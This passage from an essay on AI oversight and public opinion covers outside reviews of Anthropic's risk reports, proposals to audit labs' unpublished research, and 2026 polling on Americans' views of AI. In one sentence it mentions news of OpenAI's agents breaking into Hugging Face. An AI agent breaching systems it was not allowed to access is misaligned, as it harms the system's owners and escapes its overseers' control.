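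METR's record with the same company helps show how far to trust that judgement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research. It accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate, partly because the argument relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published its original criticism alongside a version updated for the company's expected corrections, which it probably would not have done if it were anxious to please Anthropic.

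The terms of outside reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some of their method in response to its comments. But a right of veto affects what readers can infer even if the company never uses it, because the public might not have known the review existed if Anthropic had blocked it.

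METR also had only limited access to the company. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews. It would need the labs' permission to investigate again. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but he urged Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena wouldn't require the company's consent, and legislators could read the evidence without publishing it.

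The same approach would suit research on jobs. An outside economist could read all the studies a lab's economic team had completed, compare them with what the lab had published, and report how many unfavourable results were missing. The report need not reveal anything about customers or products. It would settle whether OpenAI has withheld unfavourable findings by its economists, which outsiders have so far had to judge from unnamed sources and the company's denials.

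### Public opinion in 2026

Polls give little sign that the companies' channels have made Americans comfortable with AI, if that was their aim. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In one, a September poll by Quinnipiac, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That figure combines people who are frightened with people who agree, when asked, that the subject is a little worrying.

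Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs predates most of the channels companies use to shape the debate. In an August 2024 survey, published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 64 per cent of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. TBPN did not exist at the time of the survey, and Leading the Future started about a year later.

Growing distrust in polls doesn't show that the companies wasted their money. A poll measures what people think after everything that has happened to them, including the news about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and any layoffs at their own workplace. It doesn't measure what they would have thought without the companies' messages. Suppose that distrust rises from 50 to 60 per cent in towns that see a campaign and from 50 to 68 per cent in similar towns that don't. Distrust has grown everywhere, but the campaign has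 kept it eight points lower than it would otherwise have been.

National averages are also the wrong measure for several of these channels. A sample of a thousand adults would include too few of TBPN's regular viewers to measure any effect on them. A company that persuades 20 senators' aides or a few dozen large investors may get what it wants even if the public still dislikes it.

Some of the messages were meant to warn people rather than reassure them. Amodei has spent much of the year telling people that AI is moving too fast and could threaten humanity, and most Americans now agree with him about the pace. His essays may have contributed to that, but so may films, other critics and people's own experience with chatbots, and a poll can't separate these influences. The two political networks also make any overall figure harder to interpret, because one side's success would partly cancel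 the other's.

A campaign can also change what people want done about AI without changing how worried they are. Someone who fears for her job may come to support beating China in AI, or letting a few large labs write the testing rules, and still tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast. To detect that change, researchers would have to survey the same people several times, record which messages they had seen, and ask which remedies they support and whom they would put in charge. Comparing people who saw a message with people who didn't could still mislead, because advertisers choose their audiences. Researchers would need to decide at random who sees the message, or persuade a campaign to withhold its ads from some randomly chosen towns.
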